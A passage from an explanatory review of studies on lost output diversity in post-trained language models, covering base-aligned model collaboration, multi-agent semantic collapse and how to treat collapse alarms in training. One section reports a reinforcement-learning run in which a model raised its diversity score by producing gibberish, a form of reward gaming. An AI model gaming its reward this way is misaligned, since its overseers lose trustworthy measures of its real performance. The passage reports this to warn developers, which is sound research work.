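Automatic quality scores also rose, by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations for the extra sentence alone, but no person rated the results. For slogans, the quality score measured how rarely a slogan reused phrases from the others, which is close to measuring diversity again. The gain from the extra sentence remained when the researchers left slogans out.

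### Borrowing from the base model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine a post-trained ("aligned") model with its base model during generation. Post-training makes answers better but less varied. Out of ten answers to a prompt, Llama 3 8B gave 8.1 distinct ones as a base model and 2.6 after post-training, while the average quality score rose from 1.3 to 7.6.

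The BACo software chooses between a base model and an aligned model token by token. In the best version, the aligned model writes the next token whenever its most likely choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes it if the base model's most likely choice has a probability below a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text.

Wang and colleagues tested this with two quality measures and 11 diversity measures, including embedding distance and the Vendi score. For each pair of measures, they plotted diversity against quality at different settings and computed the area under the curve. The average area was 0.403 for BACo and 0.261 for the best competing method. On the *Artificial Hivemind* prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 15% of BACo's results fell below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p sampling at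 the same quality score, so most of BACo's results were still above 0.6.

Of the three methods, BACo has the best evidence from human evaluation. Four annotators preferred its sets for diversity on 79% of one group of prompts and 64% of another. They also rated its quality higher (4.04 against 2.83 out of 5 on the first group). However, they agreed only loosely about diversity.

The switching rule seems to matter less than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe random switching as mostly adding variety in wording. Yet its average area on the semantic measures was 0.409, higher than three of their five designed rules and not far below the best (0.452). Much of the benefit may come from simply mixing in the base model. When they paired two aligned models, the area over all the measures was 0.014, compared with 0.474 for the base and aligned pair on the same prompts.

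A developer who trained the model will have its base version, but most users of a commercial model won't. With a high threshold, BACo also tends to end its answers too soon.

### Thirteen interventions that failed

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* reports much less hopeful results. Kong, Lai and colleagues had three copies of a language model talk to one another with no task or topic. The copies took turns in random order, and a memory system gave them earlier parts of the conversation. The main experiment ran each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times for 1,000 rounds.

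The team pooled the text from every ten rounds, embedded it, and tracked three main quantities:

- Lexical diversity is the number of different words used so far.
- Within-run diversity is the cosine distance between the current ten rounds and the first ten.
- Cross-run diversity is the average pairwise distance between separate runs at the same point in the conversation.

The vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it began. Text from the last 500 rounds was on average only 0.192 away from the first ten rounds. The effective number of topics per ten rounds, measured from word counts rather than embeddings, also fell, from 2.4 early on to 1.6 at the end. The Vendi score, which has a maximum of 1, fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.696. The gap between the models and people was larger, with passages on average 0.38 apart for the models and 0.65 apart in Reddit discussions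 of the same questions.

The embeddings seem to have been adequate for this. Two language model judges rated the similarity of 200 pairs of excerpts without seeing the distances, and their ratings correlated with cosine distance at −0.86 and −0.72.

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds. They changed the temperature, the length limit, the prompts, how the software selected memories, and the rule for choosing tokens, and they also removed the memory. They mixed different models, varied the number of copies from one to ten, used uncensored models, weakened a model's tendency to agree, inserted unrelated text every 30 rounds, and switched to other software for running the agents. None reliably broadened the conversations. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but its cross-run diversity fell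 from 0.45 to 0.02. A rule that penalized similarity to recent messages cut a Llama model's cross-run diversity from 0.21 to 0.11.

Some of these failures may be false negatives. A prompt that told the models not to repeat themselves raised within-run diversity in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of the gains was statistically significant. With only three runs per condition, a modest effect could easily go undetected. However, the prompt didn't increase cross-run diversity.

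### The score that recovered without the diversity

The thirteenth intervention was reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step, the model wrote six candidate messages, and the software rewarded those whose meaning was far from the last two rounds, from the other copies' messages and from the start of the conversation. The reward included a penalty for moving too far from the original model but no term for quality.

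Judged by the scores alone, this was the only success, with a statistically significant rise of 0.259 in cross-run diversity. But the transcripts were full of nonsense. In one run, the copies repeated "next" and "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with scraps of computer code. In another, they repeated fragments about doing things in a "mathematical" way. The runs were far apart because each had settled on different gibberish.

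Within-run diversity also rose, by 0.403 when measured from the first ten rounds, but the gain was only 0.094 and no longer significant when measured from the second ten. The model had jumped away from sensible text early on and changed little after that.

A developer who watched only the average pairwise distance would have seen it recover and concluded that the fix had worked. Lexical diversity gave a better warning here, because the vocabulary stopped growing. Nonsense doesn't always raise the distance. At a temperature of 2 the text was often incoherent too, but the cross-run distance collapsed for some models, perhaps because encoders give long stretches of random words similar embeddings. After any intervention, someone has to read the outputs or at least measure their quality separately.

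### Can prompts and sampling restore lost diversity?

The thirteen failures and the successes with prompts can be reconciled because they concern different problems. Kong and colleagues suspect that collapse comes from feedback, in which text already in the conversation makes similar text more likely. A single model repeatedly given its own output showed the same leveling off. When a developer samples sixteen separate answers to a prompt, each starts afresh, so this feedback can't build up across them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a better prompt can make those answers more diverse. Kong and colleagues also say that untested methods might still allow recovery from collapse.

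The prompting results show that post-trained models can still generate ideas they rarely produce by default. GPT-5.4 could list five directions for a story and write in each of them, with no change to its weights.

The evidence suggests that prompts can't recover all of the lost diversity. The study of anchorless methods had no base models for comparison, so it can't show what share of the loss was recovered. Springer and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several stories in one conversation raised diversity, but a gap with the base model remained. BACo departs further from ordinary sampling by using a second set of weights, so its results are hardly evidence that the post-trained model itself had kept the diversity.

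Methods applied at inference, such as prompting, can recover ideas the model still has, but probably not ideas it has lost. Prompts also help only the people who use them. Anyone who samples the model without them and trains on the results will still be training on narrow outputs.

### When the alarm may be false

In the earlier example of a fairly accurate alarm, only 16 of 65 alarms were true. If the developer rolled back 200 steps after every alarm, they would lose about 810 steps of training for each collapse caught, about 610 of them to false alarms. Changing the reward could do harm beyond wasting compute, since an entropy bonus in a healthy run might make the model less accurate. By contrast, an extra sentence in the prompt uses about 10% more tokens, and the developer can remove it the next day.

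It makes sense to start with responses that take little effort and can be undone, such as saving the current checkpoint and reading more outputs. The prompting methods could also help diagnose the problem, although nobody seems to have tried this. If asking for five directions produces good ideas that ordinary sampling no longer does, the model has not lost them and the run can probably continue for a while. If the ideas appear at an earlier checkpoint but not at the current one, even with the better prompt, the case for rolling back is much stronger.

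When the evidence is mixed, the developer could continue the original run and start a second one from an earlier checkpoint with broader data or a different reward. This uses more compute while both runs continue, but the original run loses no progress if the alarm was false.

Saved checkpoints also make lead time less critical. If a healthy checkpoint exists, an alarm that comes 100 steps late wastes 100 steps of training, so the developer can wait for a second check before acting. Lead time matters more once the model is public or its outputs have gone into another model's training data, because neither can be undone. A more sensitive threshold is reasonable just before either step, when a false alarm causes only a short delay. The developer should run that check with the plain prompts used throughout training, since a diversifying prompt would raise the score and hide the loss of diversity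 in the weights.
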